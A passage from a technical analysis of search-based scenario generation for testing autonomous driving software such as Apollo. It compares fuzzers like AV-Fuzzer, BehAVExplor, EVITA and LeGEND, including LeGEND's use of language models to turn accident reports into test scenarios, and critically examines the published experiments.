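A search can find the same crash again for two reasons, which are often conflated in arguments for top-down generation. A search confined to the parameter ranges of a cut-in scenario can find only cut-ins, whatever its fitness function. AV-Fuzzer can assemble many other situations from its manoeuvres, but its fitness function draws it back to those that have already scored well. Widening the logical scenario solves the first problem, but the second may persist until the fitness function is changed.

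The five types that Li and colleagues found suggest that AV-Fuzzer's boundaries were fairly wide:

- A vehicle overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in and slows down.
- The ego vehicle plans a long curve around two slow vehicles, keeps to the plan when one of them speeds up, and hits the other.
- A slow vehicle drifts into the ego vehicle's lane.
- The vehicle in front runs into a stationary one and stops dead, and the ego vehicle cannot brake in time.
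- Apollo perceives two vehicles travelling side by side as one vehicle in the next lane, and drives into the other.

AV-Fuzzer found all five of these without a catalogue of functional scenarios. Such a catalogue would need several entries to cover them, and one based on human accidents might well omit the last, because few human drivers would mistake two cars for one.

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the fitness function matters. They compared AV-Fuzzer with a search that built on its algorithm but at first rewarded the number of conflicts, moments when two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. In the new search, single parents produced several types of collision. Chen and colleagues also changed the mutations, so the new fitness function may not fully explain the difference. But a wider boundary cannot explain it, because both searches used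 the same road and the same number of NPC vehicles.

### Rewarding variety as well as danger

If the fitness function causes the repetition, one remedy is to reward variety as well as danger, though the two often conflict because the most unusual scenario in a population may be harmless. Combining them into a single score would also force the tester to decide how much novelty should count as equal to a metre of distance.

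Multi-objective search avoids that decision by comparing scenarios on each objective separately. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The scenarios that no other scenario dominates form the Pareto front. In this invented example, a small distance and a large difference are both desirable:

| Scenario | Closest distance to the ego vehicle | Difference from earlier scenarios |
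|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m | 2 |
| B | 2 m | 6 |
| C | 3 m | 5 |
| D | 6 m | 9 |

B dominates C because it is both closer and more unusual. A, B and D form the Pareto front, even though B is not best on either objective. A search that rewarded only closeness would favour A and probably lose D, but a multi-objective search keeps D as a possible parent.

The usual algorithm, NSGA-II, sorts the population into successive fronts. When it has to choose within a front, it prefers scenarios whose scores have few close neighbours. This spreads the population over different scores, but scenarios with different scores can still lead to the same kind of crash. The result depends on how the diversity objective measures difference, and researchers have measured it in very different ways.

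### What counts as different

*MOSAT* (2022) combines a multi-objective search for dangerous and diverse scenarios with motif patterns, which are sequences of simple manoeuvres that tend to challenge a driving system. One example might be overtaking and then braking. Inserting a whole motif changes a scenario much more than altering one entry, so the search can reach a new situation without passing through harmless, low-scoring ones. MOSAT exposed 11 types of violation in Apollo and found six more distinct violations than existing techniques on the same road.

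A motif resembles a small functional scenario, since somebody has to decide which sequences are challenging, but MOSAT uses it as a building block that the search can combine with other manoeuvres. Chen and colleagues observed that motifs led to many types early on. Because motifs are fixed combinations, however, they also limited which patterns could appear, and the number of types levelled off once the search had found the common ones.

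*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) measures variety by what the ego vehicle does. It divides the recording of each run into short windows and groups windows with similar movements, so each run becomes a sequence of standard behaviours. If the ego vehicle follows a slow car in one run and passes it in another, the two runs count as different even if the slow car behaves identically. It keeps a new scenario for further mutation if the scenario's sequence differs enough from all earlier ones, or if the scenario came closer to a violation than the one it was mutated from.

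BehAVExplor also stores scenarios that end in a violation separately from those it mutates, so it never mutates a scenario that has already produced one. It can still mutate a near miss, and the offspring may all crash in the same way. The tool selects the next scenario to mutate based on how often the scenario's offspring have failed, how close it came to a violation and how often it has already been chosen.

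BehAVExplor found 61.8% more violations on average than its baselines, and 7.2 more unique violations than the best of them, AV-Fuzzer. But BehAVExplor can also change each NPC vehicle's route, while AV-Fuzzer changes only the vehicle's movements along its route. The improvement therefore comes from both a wider search space and better guidance, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

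In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind LeGEND, argue that the ego vehicle's behaviour is too coarse a measure. It doesn't distinguish a change into an empty lane from a change towards an occupied one. Their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, divides the area around the ego vehicle into cells. For each moment it records which cells contain a vehicle, whether the ego vehicle is accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or carrying on as before, and whether a collision occurs. It then estimates which of these conditions caused the violation and treats a sufficiently new combination of causes as a new kind of violation. It concentrates its mutations on the NPC vehicles with the strongest estimated effect, so it seldom alters vehicles that play no part, such as a car in the opposite lane.

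By this measure, Causal-Fuzzer found 98.4 diverse violations on average, compared with 42.4 for the best of three baselines. The margin is hard to interpret because the definition used to count diverse violations also guided Causal-Fuzzer's search, but not the baselines'. The causal estimates are also open to doubt because they come from a linear model that assumes continuous random noise, while the tool gives it yes-or-no variables.

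*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) removes closeness to a collision from the fitness functions. Its tool, EVITA, starts from random concrete scenarios on a fixed map, with no functional description, and the software under test drives every vehicle. EVITA counts an interaction whenever a vehicle changes its planned path, probably because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign, and classifies the change by direction, such as left or backwards. NSGA-II then maximizes the number of interactions and how much a scenario's mix of interactions differs from all earlier mixes, while keeping the number of vehicles small.

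Cavaleri and colleagues compare EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also runs the tested software in several vehicles. They argue that DoppelTest finds the same issues many times because it uses the test criteria themselves as fitness functions. EVITA produced a greater variety of interactions, but its search rewards that variety, so the result is stronger evidence about the search than about the software's faults, though they report that EVITA also exposed a broad range of critical scenarios.

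EVITA records its interactions on a grid adapted from the "feature maps" of Riccio and colleagues. One axis shows how far the planned path moved forwards or backwards, and the other shows how far it moved left or right. EVITA uses the grid to measure variety, but a grid can also control selection. MAP-Elites, another evolutionary algorithm, keeps the best scenario found so far in each cell, so a new scenario can replace only the one already in its cell. In the roulette example, the near-miss cut-ins could fill only their own cells, and a mild scenario alone in its cell would be kept.

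This works rather like giving each functional scenario an equal quota of tests, except that the algorithm assigns a scenario to a cell after simulating it. A tester can plan 20 cut-ins but not 20 runs in which Apollo swerves left. But the grid may include behaviour that nobody thought to catalogue.

Some tools instead remove duplicate violations from the results. This saves engineers from studying the same crash repeatedly, but the search has already run the simulations that produced the duplicates.

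### How far the logical scenario limits the search

Tang and colleagues, in their paper on LeGEND, accept that a diversity objective helps, but they direct their objection about the limits of the logical scenario at BehAVExplor and MOSAT, among others. The force of the objection depends on how much a search can change, which varies greatly:

| Search space | What stays fixed | What the search can change |
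|---|---|---|
| The cut-in box | Road, one NPC vehicle and its manoeuvre | Two speeds and a gap |
| One logical scenario in LeGEND | Road, NPC vehicles and the order of their manoeuvres | Starting positions, speeds and the timing of manoeuvres, within ranges |
| AV-Fuzzer | Road, NPC vehicles and their starting states | Every manoeuvre and speed of each NPC vehicle |
| BehAVExplor | Static surroundings | The route of each NPC vehicle, and its positions and speeds along the way |
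| EVITA | Map | The number of vehicles, their starting points, speeds and destinations, and the timing of traffic lights |

The objection holds for the narrow spaces, including LeGEND's own. Within each logical scenario, LeGEND runs a multi-objective search. One objective is diversity, measured as the average distance between scenarios in parameter space. A cut-in at 12 m/s and another at 19 m/s are far apart on this measure but may still end in the same rear-end collision.

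The objection is true of AV-Fuzzer's space but explains little. If a search misses a type of collision that another search found on the same road with the same manoeuvres available, the boundary of the space cannot be the reason. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AV-Fuzzer stopped finding new types well before it had exhausted its space. BehAVExplor can also reroute the NPC vehicles, so a single search may pass through situations that a catalogue would list separately.

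Even the widest of these search spaces excludes some violations. EVITA has no pedestrians, so it cannot find failures to yield to them, however strongly it rewards variety. AV-Fuzzer on a straight road cannot produce a crash at an intersection. To find these violations, someone has to add pedestrians or choose another map, which is a decision at the functional level.

Catalogues also have limits. Tang, Cheng and colleagues criticize methods based on accident reports for depending on a limited supply of data. LeGEND's experiments used 20 reports, which yield fairly narrow search spaces. A wide search can also reach some of the scenarios in those spaces. For example, two NPC vehicles that can change lanes and speed every second can reproduce many of the lane-change collisions in the reports. A wide search may take thousands of simulations to find a particular collision, whereas a top-down search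 starts there and stays for as long as the tester chooses.

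## How LeGEND turns an accident report into a search

A top-down search starts in the tester's chosen category only if translating words into parameters preserves that category. LeGEND translates in several steps. Tang and colleagues illustrate them with case 2005004496082 from the accident reports of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Three vehicles, V1, V2 and V3, were travelling in different lanes of a straight road. V1 tried to change lanes while overtaking V2, but they were too close and collided. The impact pushed V2 left into V3.

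### From sentences to a template

Accident reports are long and contain much that a simulation doesn't need, so LeGEND uses a first language model to extract the road structure and an "interactive pattern sequence" instead of asking for a finished scenario straight away. The sequence is a short text that gives each vehicle's initial state and intended action, then lists interactions between pairs of vehicles in chronological order. Typically, one vehicle acts and the other responds. The prompt states the task, shows the format and gives rules, one of which limits the verbs to brake, decelerate, accelerate, swerve left and swerve right.

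LeGEND then checks the format, for example whether every interaction involves exactly two vehicles, and queries the model again if the check fails. The check catches malformed text but not false statements, so a sequence that swapped V1 and V2 throughout would still pass.

A second model converts the sequence into a template in a small formal language. The template lists the vehicles' starting states (lane, position and speed) and then the actions of the NPC vehicles, which can accelerate, decelerate or change lanes. Each action has a target speed and a place in the order of events, and a lane change also has a target lane. The prompt includes one example template, which Tang and colleagues judged sufficient because the sequence and the template have such similar formats.

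The template still needs a range for every parameter. The second model generates some ranges, but they can allow physically impossible scenarios. For example, it might give two cars in the same lane starting positions of 0 to 5 metres and 5 to 10 metres. The search could then place one car at 4 metres and the other at 6, and since a car is about 4.5 metres long, they would overlap at the start. LeGEND therefore uses a default range, taken from earlier research and map documentation, unless the generated range is valid and more precise.

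Finally, LeGEND chooses the ego vehicle. It counts each vehicle's active manoeuvres in the sequence, picks the vehicle with the fewest (V3 in the example) and deletes that vehicle's actions from the template so that the driving software can control it. The vehicles that caused the accident remain NPC vehicles, which is meant to make the test more challenging.

In simplified form, and with invented numbers, the example develops like this:

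| Stage | The three-vehicle accident at this stage |
|---|---|
| Accident report | V1 hits V2 while changing lanes, and the impact pushes V2 into V3 |
| Interactive pattern sequence | V1 swerves towards V2; V2 swerves left towards V3 |
| Template | V1 changes lanes and decelerates; V2 changes lanes; the software drives V3 |
| Logical scenario | V1 starts 20 to 40 m along its lane at 10 to 20 m/s, and so on |
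| Concrete scenario | V1 starts 30 m along its lane at 14 m/s, and so on |

### A small search for every report

LeGEND runs a separate genetic search for each logical scenario. The algorithm selects parents by tournament, comparing a few randomly drawn scenarios and keeping the best. Crossover swaps a whole NPC vehicle between parents, and mutation keeps every value within its range. Selection favours scenarios on the Pareto front of three objectives.

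The first objective is the minimum headway distance, the smallest distance between the "heads" of the ego vehicle and any NPC vehicle during the run. LeGEND records a scenario as critical when this distance falls below a threshold such as the length of a vehicle. If "head" means the front of the car, two cars driving safely side by side can have a smaller headway distance than two cars in a rear-end collision. In lanes 3.5 metres wide, the fronts of the side-by-side cars are only 3.5 metres apart, while the fronts of the colliding cars are still a car length apart, about 4.5 metres. Tang and colleagues counted only actual collisions in their experiments, but the search could still favour harmless side-by-side driving.

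The second objective, the acceleration change rate, measures how much the ego vehicle had to react. LeGEND finds the moments at which the ego vehicle's acceleration a reaches a peak or a trough and compares them in pairs. Over a run of length T,

f_ACR = (number of pairs with |a(t₁) − a(t₂)| ≥ η) / T,

where η is a threshold. Suppose that in a 20-second run the ego vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s², brakes at 3 m/s² for another car and then accelerates at 1 m/s² again. With η at 2 m/s², two of the three pairs count, so the rate is 0.1 per second. The search looks for high rates.

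The third objective, the average distance between scenarios in parameter space, depends on the units of the parameters. Unless the tester rescales them, a difference of 30 metres in starting position counts for far more than a difference of 5 m/s in speed.

LeGEND therefore pursues diversity at two levels. The choice of reports determines which manoeuvres occur, and the third objective spreads the values within each logical scenario. Replacing a lane-change accident with a rear-end one requires a different report. Tang and colleagues selected the reports once, before the search began, choosing 20 that covered different roads and numbers of vehicles. These led to 11 types of violation, so reports and violation types did not correspond one to one.

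For each report, LeGEND sets the population size to the number of statements in the template and searches for at most ten generations, so a template with five statements gets up to 50 simulations and one with nine gets up to 90. The total of 1,400 simulations averages 70 per report, which is consistent with an average of seven statements per template. A longer description can get more simulations even if it is no more likely to lead to a new type of violation. A tester could easily set these limits differently, which is the kind of control that top-down generation is meant to provide.

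### How a scenario can drift away from its report

The three-vehicle example changes during translation. In the critical scenario that LeGEND found, an NPC vehicle moves into its neighbour's lane and slows down. The ego vehicle brakes slightly and drives on, but doesn't react in time when the neighbour then changes into its lane. In the real accident an impact pushed V2 sideways, but in the simulation V2 changes lanes on purpose. The vocabulary makes this almost inevitable, since neither the permitted verbs nor the template's actions include being hit.

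The result is still a useful test, because drivers do change lanes to avoid a car that slows down in front of them. But it doesn't test how the software handles a car knocked into its path, which may be why the tester picked this report. A small vocabulary can also reduce variety. A report of a car whose driver has fallen asleep and a report of a car changing lanes normally may both be reduced to the same lane change, so two reports the tester chose for their differences could produce one logical scenario.

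When a report didn't describe a vehicle's actions, the first language model sometimes invented them. Tang and colleagues regard this as a natural result of the models' creativity, but an invented manoeuvre can move the scenario into another category. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.8, so the same report may produce a different sequence the next time.

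Three of LeGEND's developers studied further errors in a simpler version, in which a single model wrote the logical scenario directly from the report. The search found fewer violation types with this version, and the developers compared nine cases in which it missed a type that the full version had found. According to their table, the simpler version's scenarios lacked a necessary manoeuvre in four cases and had unsuitable parameter ranges in two, though their text reverses these two figures. In two other cases, the scenarios contained redundant manoeuvres that could change which vehicle became the ego vehicle, and in one the manoeuvres were in the wrong order. In the three-vehicle example, the wrong order would make V2 change lanes before V1 gave it any reason to. The counts don't show how often these errors occur, because the developers looked only at cases where the simpler version had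 done worse.

V1 caused the accident by changing lanes too close to another car, and a developer would surely want to know whether the driving software could make the same mistake. Even with a perfect translation, LeGEND would not test this, because it gives the software the most passive role. Making V1 the ego vehicle wouldn't fully solve the problem. The tester can give the software a route that requires a lane change but cannot make it attempt one at the wrong moment.

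The search can cause drift too, even though mutation keeps every value within its range. Each range limits a single parameter, but a description often concerns the relation between two. Suppose V1 and V2 start at 30 and 40 metres in one parent and at 60 and 70 metres in the other, a gap of 10 metres in both. If crossover swaps V2, one of the offspring has V1 at 30 metres and V2 at 70, and the close overtaking manoeuvre is lost. Mutation could also turn a left lane change into a right one if the range for the target lane includes both. The conditions between parameters that Menzel and colleagues allow in a logical scenario would prevent this, but LeGEND's rules only set ranges.

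Such drift doesn't necessarily make the discovered violations less varied, since twenty reports turned into twenty different wrong scenarios would still give a varied set of tests. But the tester would lose control over the variety and might record a category as tested when the software had never encountered it.

### How accurate the translation is

Tang and colleagues tested the accuracy of LeGEND's translation in a user study with ten graduate students from their own department, six of whom had more than two years of research experience in autonomous driving. The students read five accident reports and rated their agreement with five statements about each translation on a five-point scale. They generally agreed that LeGEND had extracted the roads and initial actions correctly and that the template matched the interactive pattern sequence. Agreement about the interactions was weaker for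 two reports, both about two-vehicle accidents on curved roads. Agreement was lowest for the parameter ranges, which is why LeGEND applies rules to them.

This is weak evidence that the categories survive, because the students gave opinions and did not compare the output with an independent reference translation. One of the five reports was the three-vehicle accident. Its simulated version replaced an impact with a deliberate lane change, yet it was not among the two reports with weaker agreement about interactions. The questions may partly explain this, because the students judged the template against the interactive pattern sequence and could rate each step as accurate without comparing the template with the original report.

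Practitioners and researchers also report problems with scenarios generated by language models. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 of them, 27 of whom also answered follow-up questions. They report that 76.19% of responses described such scenarios as "not accurate (violation of real-world physical or inconsistent logic)". They don't give the number of responses behind this percentage, but it matches 16 out of 21. They also report that 81.25% of these critics were researchers, which matches 13 out of 16. The 76.19% therefore probably reflects complaints from about 16 respondents, rather than the share of generated scenarios that are wrong.

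Many of these complaints also concern realism rather than the category. Liao and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates instantly from 0 to 100 mph. A cut-in by such a car is unrealistic but still belongs to the cut-in category. Their other example, a vehicle that stops at an intersection but is still described as moving, could change the category. Still, about 65% of the survey's ratings of language models in testing and driving were favourable. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and likewise found both strong results and frequent poor outputs.

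LeGEND used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its error rate is weak evidence of how newer models perform. Later studies have measured accuracy more directly, with very different results.

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) report the highest figures in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on reports from another NHTSA database. The model receives the written summary of the crash, the accident sketch and the relevant traffic rules. It fills in a fixed form covering the weather, the time of day, the road, the vehicles and the rule that someone broke, then checks each entry against the evidence. A conventional program, rather than the language model, turns the form into a script in Scenic, a programming language whose scenarios can contain ranges and probabilities instead of exact values.

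Safa and colleagues compared the completed forms with versions written by hand for 50 cases. All the entries for surroundings and roads were correct, as were 98% for broken rules and 97% for vehicles. They attribute the remaining errors mainly to vague legal language and unclear arrows in the sketches. Two assessors also compared 20 simulated variants with the original accidents and usually found a good match. However, the form describes behaviour in short phrases such as "go forward" or "turn left", so an entry can be correct and still omit much of what happened. Safa and colleagues also stress that annotators must agree closely for the versions written by hand to be a reliable reference, but they give no figure for that agreement.

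In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave the language model the harder task of writing the Scenic code piece by piece. They tested it on 123 descriptions, 47 from NHTSA and the rest from United Nations regulations and a driving benchmark. With Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model than LeGEND's, 76% of the scripts ran. Human evaluators scored how well the scenarios that ran matched their descriptions, and the average was 91% for roads but only 58% for moving objects. If scripts that failed to run are counted as zero, the score for moving objects falls to about 44%.

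This is the most worrying result for top-down generation, because a scenario's category depends mostly on its moving objects. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that also uses language models to turn collision reports into Scenic programs, had milder problems of the same kind. It describes the remaining errors as minor, but they mainly involved spatial relations and complex behaviour.

A newer model alone doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues got no working scripts from Gemini 3 Flash with a plain prompt, and reached 76% only after adding instructions about the language, reasoning steps, worked examples and similar code. Two earlier methods reached 30% and 16% with the same model. It is much easier for a model to choose correctly from a form's limited options than to write a correct manoeuvre in free-form code. Results are also hard to compare across studies, because, as *A Survey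 on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found, the field has no standard measure of scenario quality.

### When the report does not contain the answer

Some of the difficulty lies in the reports. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, gave six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, police descriptions of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models had to classify six features of each crash or answer "unknown". Every model answered "unknown" more than half the time. Their other answers matched the official database 88 to 95% of the time.

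The models matched the database on the manner of the crash, the feature closest to a functional category, in 53 to 79% of cases. Always guessing "single vehicle" would have matched it in 54.5%. The best model classified 18% of the crashes at an angle as head-on, which would put them in a different functional scenario. Some disagreements may be errors in the database. The descriptions also averaged only 35 words, far shorter than the reports LeGEND uses. Bharati and colleagues tested whether models can extract facts, but not whether they can build a simulation.

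A simulator needs a starting speed, so when a report gives none, Safa and colleagues use 10 m/s as a base value. When a report doesn't give the vehicles' relative direction, they assume the vehicles were travelling in opposite directions, because this is the most dangerous arrangement. Unlike the assumed speed, the assumed direction can change the accident's category, turning a rear-end accident into a head-on one.

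A person could catch many such changes by comparing each template with its report. The students in LeGEND's user study needed about five minutes per report, so checking all 20 would take less than two hours, compared with more than twelve hours of simulation. At that rate, checking all 2,538 cases in the database that Safa and colleagues sampled would take over 200 hours.

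## Head-to-head experiments on the number of violation types

Two teams have compared LeGEND with searches that have no functional level, with conflicting results. Tang and colleagues found that LeGEND produced nearly three times as many violation types as AV-Fuzzer. Chen and colleagues later found that their own search, which starts from random scenarios, produced more types than LeGEND. Differences in roads, vehicle numbers and search algorithms explain much of the disagreement. The driving software doesn't explain it, because both teams tested Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator.

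### LeGEND against AV-Fuzzer and random generation

Tang and colleagues gave each method 1,400 simulations, repeated the experiment five times and averaged the results. LeGEND used its 20 accident reports, while a random generator chose NPC vehicles and their actions without guidance. Because perception in the simulator is delayed, the team bypassed Apollo's perception software and sent Apollo the true positions of the other vehicles. The experiment could therefore reveal faults in planning and control but not in perception. It could not reproduce the crash type in which Apollo mistook two cars for one, which was among the five that Li and colleagues originally found with AV-Fuzzer.

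The results below cover only collisions, grouped into types by what the vehicles did beforehand. They include the simplified version of LeGEND, in which a single language model translates the reports.

| | LeGEND | LeGEND with one model | Random | AV-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 96 | 28 | 64 | 297 |
| Violation types | 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Types divided by collisions | 11.5% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
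| Simulations to the first collision | 11 | 81 | 35 | 14 |
| Simulations to the last new type | 1,354 | 982 | 642 | 594 |
| Seconds per simulation | 32.1 | 31.9 | 46.2 | 46.6 |

In the text, Tang and colleagues also report five types for AV-Fuzzer in one place and a rate of 1.6% in another. Four types among 297 collisions make 1.3% and five make 1.7%, so they may have counted a borderline type in some places but not others. Either way, LeGEND found the most types, including every type that the two baselines found and seven that neither did. Its lead in reaching the first collision is too small to matter, given standard deviations of 5 simulations for LeGEND and 7 for AV-Fuzzer.

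LeGEND also took less time per test, about 0.7 times as long as random testing, whereas Böhme and Paul assumed that systematic tests take longer. Tang and colleagues explain that calls to the language models take little time and that LeGEND's scenarios are simpler to simulate. Their figure excludes the time spent choosing 20 suitable reports. In LeGEND's 12.5 hours, AV-Fuzzer would have completed about 960 simulations, still well past the point where it usually found its last new violation type.

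LeGEND's steady discovery of new violation types is probably an artefact of searching one report at a time. Tang and colleagues stress that it kept finding new types throughout the experiment, while the other methods levelled off within 700 simulations. But their published code finishes with one report before starting the next, and at an average of 70 simulations per report, simulation 1,354 falls in the last one. The steady growth therefore depends on the order of the reports, and shuffling them would change the curve but not its end point. The growth doesn't show that LeGEND would have found a twelfth type with more simulations on the same 20 reports.

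### How much the fixed road explains

AV-Fuzzer has little ability to change the road or the number of NPC vehicles, so Tang and colleagues ran it on one road with a constant number of vehicles. They give a straight road with two NPC vehicles as an example. If the road they used was straight, AV-Fuzzer could not have found the five of LeGEND's 11 violation types that happened on curves, but it found four of the other six. The comparison is then 6 against 4 instead of 11 against 4, though LeGEND found its six with only part of its budget because it also had to search the curves. The constant number of vehicles probably mattered less, since none of the 11 types involves more than two NPC vehicles.

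The road also affects how many types there are to find. Some manoeuvres appear twice in the list of 11, once on a straight road and once on a curve, although a rule based only on the vehicles' actions would count each of them once. These include cut-ins from the next lane and cases where an NPC vehicle crosses the middle lane and then cuts in front of the ego vehicle. Merging such pairs would leave about eight types. Keeping them separate could be justified, because on a curve Apollo has to brake and steer at the same time and may fail for a different reason. But if the road helps to define a type, a method that has only one road has fewer types to find.

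Choosing a curved road is a decision at the functional level, so LeGEND deserves some credit for including one. A tester could make the same decision for AV-Fuzzer by running it for 700 simulations on a straight road and 700 on a curve. Since AV-Fuzzer found all its violation types within 700 simulations, it would have missed few or none of them on the straight road. Tang and colleagues didn't run that control. It would have separated the benefit of varying the road, which needs only a list of two roads, from the benefit of starting with detailed accident reports.

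AV-Fuzzer is also a fairly weak baseline. *SimADFuzz* (2024) reports a six-hour comparison on a different driving system, InterFuser, in which AV-Fuzzer found only 3 unique violations, while three other fuzzers found 18, 26 and 35. Those totals include lane violations, which AV-Fuzzer's fitness function doesn't reward, so the gap partly reflects different goals. Still, a method can find many more violations than AV-Fuzzer without a catalogue of functional scenarios.

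A setting in the code can also distort a baseline. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes an attempt to replicate an earlier comparison between random testing and a method based on reinforcement learning. The published code had an initially undocumented switch for how violations were detected. By default, the program detected violations in random tests only from the distances between objects, without using the simulator's sensors for collisions and lane crossings. The replicators had to run the random baseline with both settings. Nobody has published a similar check of LeGEND's baselines. The random generator is the harder baseline to interpret because Tang and colleagues don't specify which roads it used.

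### The type exposure rate

Tang and colleagues divide the number of types by the number of critical scenarios to get a "type exposure rate", which they use as evidence that LeGEND finds diverse scenarios effectively. LeGEND's rate of 11.5% is nearly nine times AV-Fuzzer's. But a method can raise its rate by finding fewer violations. A search that stopped after its first collision would score 100%. Once a search has found every type it can reach, each further collision lowers its score, even though the number of types stays the same. The version of LeGEND with one model scores 7.1%, compared with AV-Fuzzer's 1.3%, although it found only two types and AV-Fuzzer found four.

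The rate is useful to an engineer who has to watch every recorded crash, because LeGEND produces about nine crashes for each type and AV-Fuzzer about 74. But the engineer could instead sort AV-Fuzzer's crashes automatically and watch a few from each group.

Rarefaction, a technique from ecology, allows a fair comparison of diversity when one method finds more collisions than another. It estimates how many types would appear in samples of the same size. By this measure, LeGEND's collisions are much more diverse than AV-Fuzzer's. LeGEND's 96 collisions contain 11 types, while any 96 of AV-Fuzzer's 297 would contain at most four (or five, on the higher count).

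The version with one model produced only 28 collisions, so one would expect it to show fewer types than the full LeGEND. A random sample of 28 from LeGEND's 96 collisions would contain between 10 and 11 types on average if all types were equally common. In the most uneven case possible, with 86 collisions of one type and one of each of the others, the average would be

1 + 10 × 28/96 ≈ 3.9.

The simplified version found two. Its lack of variety is therefore more than a side effect of finding fewer crashes.

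### The same reports with a poorer translation

This comparison between the two versions of LeGEND is the most informative part of the experiment, because Tang and colleagues changed only the translation and kept the reports, the search algorithm and the number of simulations the same. That change alone reduced the number of violation types from 11 to two, no more than the random generator found. Varied accident reports evidently lead to varied violations only if the translation preserves the differences between the reports.

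The intermediate step might matter less with a newer model than LeGEND's, but Chat2Scenic's results for moving objects suggest that newer models still get manoeuvres wrong.

Three of LeGEND's developers examined why the nine types were missed. They attribute four to missing manoeuvres and two to unsuitable parameter ranges in their table, but reverse those figures in their text. The other three involved redundant or misordered manoeuvres. The discrepancy matters for the argument about functional scenarios because a missing manoeuvre puts the search in the wrong category, while unsuitable ranges confine it to the wrong part of the right category, which is a failure at the logical level. The manoeuvres or their order were wrong in seven of the nine cases by the table's figures and five by the text's, so most of the lost variety comes from losing the category either way. The developers knew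 which version had produced each scenario and had designed the better one, so a blind assessment would carry more weight.

The simplified version missed nine types, and the developers traced these misses to nine reports. This suggests that each type came from its own report, which would support the premise that different functional scenarios lead to different violations. It also suggests that nearly half of the 20 reports contributed no type of their own, and a tester who reads the reports beforehand might not be able to predict which ones. Tang and colleagues give the number of collisions of each type but no table that matches types to reports. Such a table would test the premise directly, and the published code already saves results separately for each report.

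### A search that looks for conflicts first

The rival method of Chen and colleagues rewards conflicts, without using reports or categories. A conflict occurs when the ego vehicle and an NPC vehicle pass through the same space within three seconds of each other, and the time between the two passes is the conflict time. For example, if the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and reaches a spot two seconds after an NPC vehicle crossed it, the conflict time is two seconds, but the ego vehicle was 30 metres away when the NPC vehicle passed. A search that rewards only closeness would probably discard this scenario.

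Chen and colleagues also track spatial conflicts, in which the vehicles use the same space up to 15 seconds apart. Changing the NPC vehicle's timing can turn a spatial conflict into a conflict, so spatial conflicts are promising places to mutate.

The search alternates between two stages. Conflict search favours scenarios with many conflicts and changes them through crossover and mutation. After five rounds, the tool takes the most critical scenario and runs five rounds of collision search, which begins with a population made from that scenario alone. Here the fitness function rewards short conflict times. For N conflicts with conflict times Δt_i, the score is

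F = (1/N) × Σ (3 − Δt_i) + (3 − Δt_min),

where Δt_min is the shortest of them and 3 is the limit in seconds. A scenario with conflict times of 1 and 2 seconds scores (2 + 1)/2 + 2 = 3.5. If a mutation cuts the shorter one by half a second, the score rises to 4.25, but if it cuts the longer one by the same amount, the score rises only to 3.75. The function therefore concentrates on the most dangerous conflict without ignoring the others. An additional mild conflict can even lower the score, because it reduces the average. Collecting conflicts is the job of conflict search.

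The tool also targets its mutations by picking one conflict, half the time the shortest and half the time a random one, and changing the NPC vehicle's speed just before it. If the NPC vehicle gets there first, it has to arrive later to meet the ego vehicle, so the tool either slows it by up to 2 m/s over the conflict time or brakes it by 2 to 6 m/s in the last second. If the ego vehicle gets there first, the tool increases the NPC vehicle's speed by up to 3 m/s. When both vehicles are in the same lane, the tool changes the NPC vehicle's speed only if it is in front, because from behind it would run into the back of the ego vehicle, and such a crash would reveal little about Apollo.

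An overlapping team had already tried the basic idea with the CARLA simulator and its built-in Autopilot. In *Conflict-based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Validation*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the time gaps in conflicts to guide a search. They report a diverse set of critical scenarios and better results than two widely used methods, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on Apollo or LGSVL.

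### Conflict search on one straight road

Chen and colleagues first compared their tool with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, which builds scenarios from short sequences of challenging manoeuvres. All three methods used the same straight road and the same two NPC vehicles, which started from the same places. Each method ran for 1,600 search steps, three times over. The averages were:

| | Conflict search | MOSAT | AV-Fuzzer |
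|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 310 | 266 | 302 |
| Collision types | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 7 | 13 |
| Steps to the last new type | 1,045 | 802 | 699 |

The comparison with AV-Fuzzer is much better controlled than the one in the LeGEND experiment. Both methods had the same roads, vehicles and budget and found almost the same number of collisions, but conflict search found about twice as many violation types. Neither method had a functional level, so the difference must come from how they search. The advantage over MOSAT is less certain. Conflict search found 9, 12 and 11 types in its three runs, so its worst run only matched MOSAT's average. MOSAT also found its first collision sooner than conflict search did.

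One run shows how a search without categories can move between them. Around step 1,200, conflict search found three new violation types in quick succession. In the first, an NPC vehicle starts to merge into the ego vehicle's lane, aborts when another vehicle begins to move, and is hit by the ego vehicle. In the second, an NPC vehicle overtakes a stationary one and then stays too slow. In the third, the ego vehicle sideswipes an NPC vehicle that is straddling the centre line. A catalogue would probably list these as three functional scenarios, but all three descended from one parent scenario, in which an NPC vehicle changed lanes and created possible conflicts at several places and times. The tool reached different crashes by changing that vehicle's speed at different conflicts.

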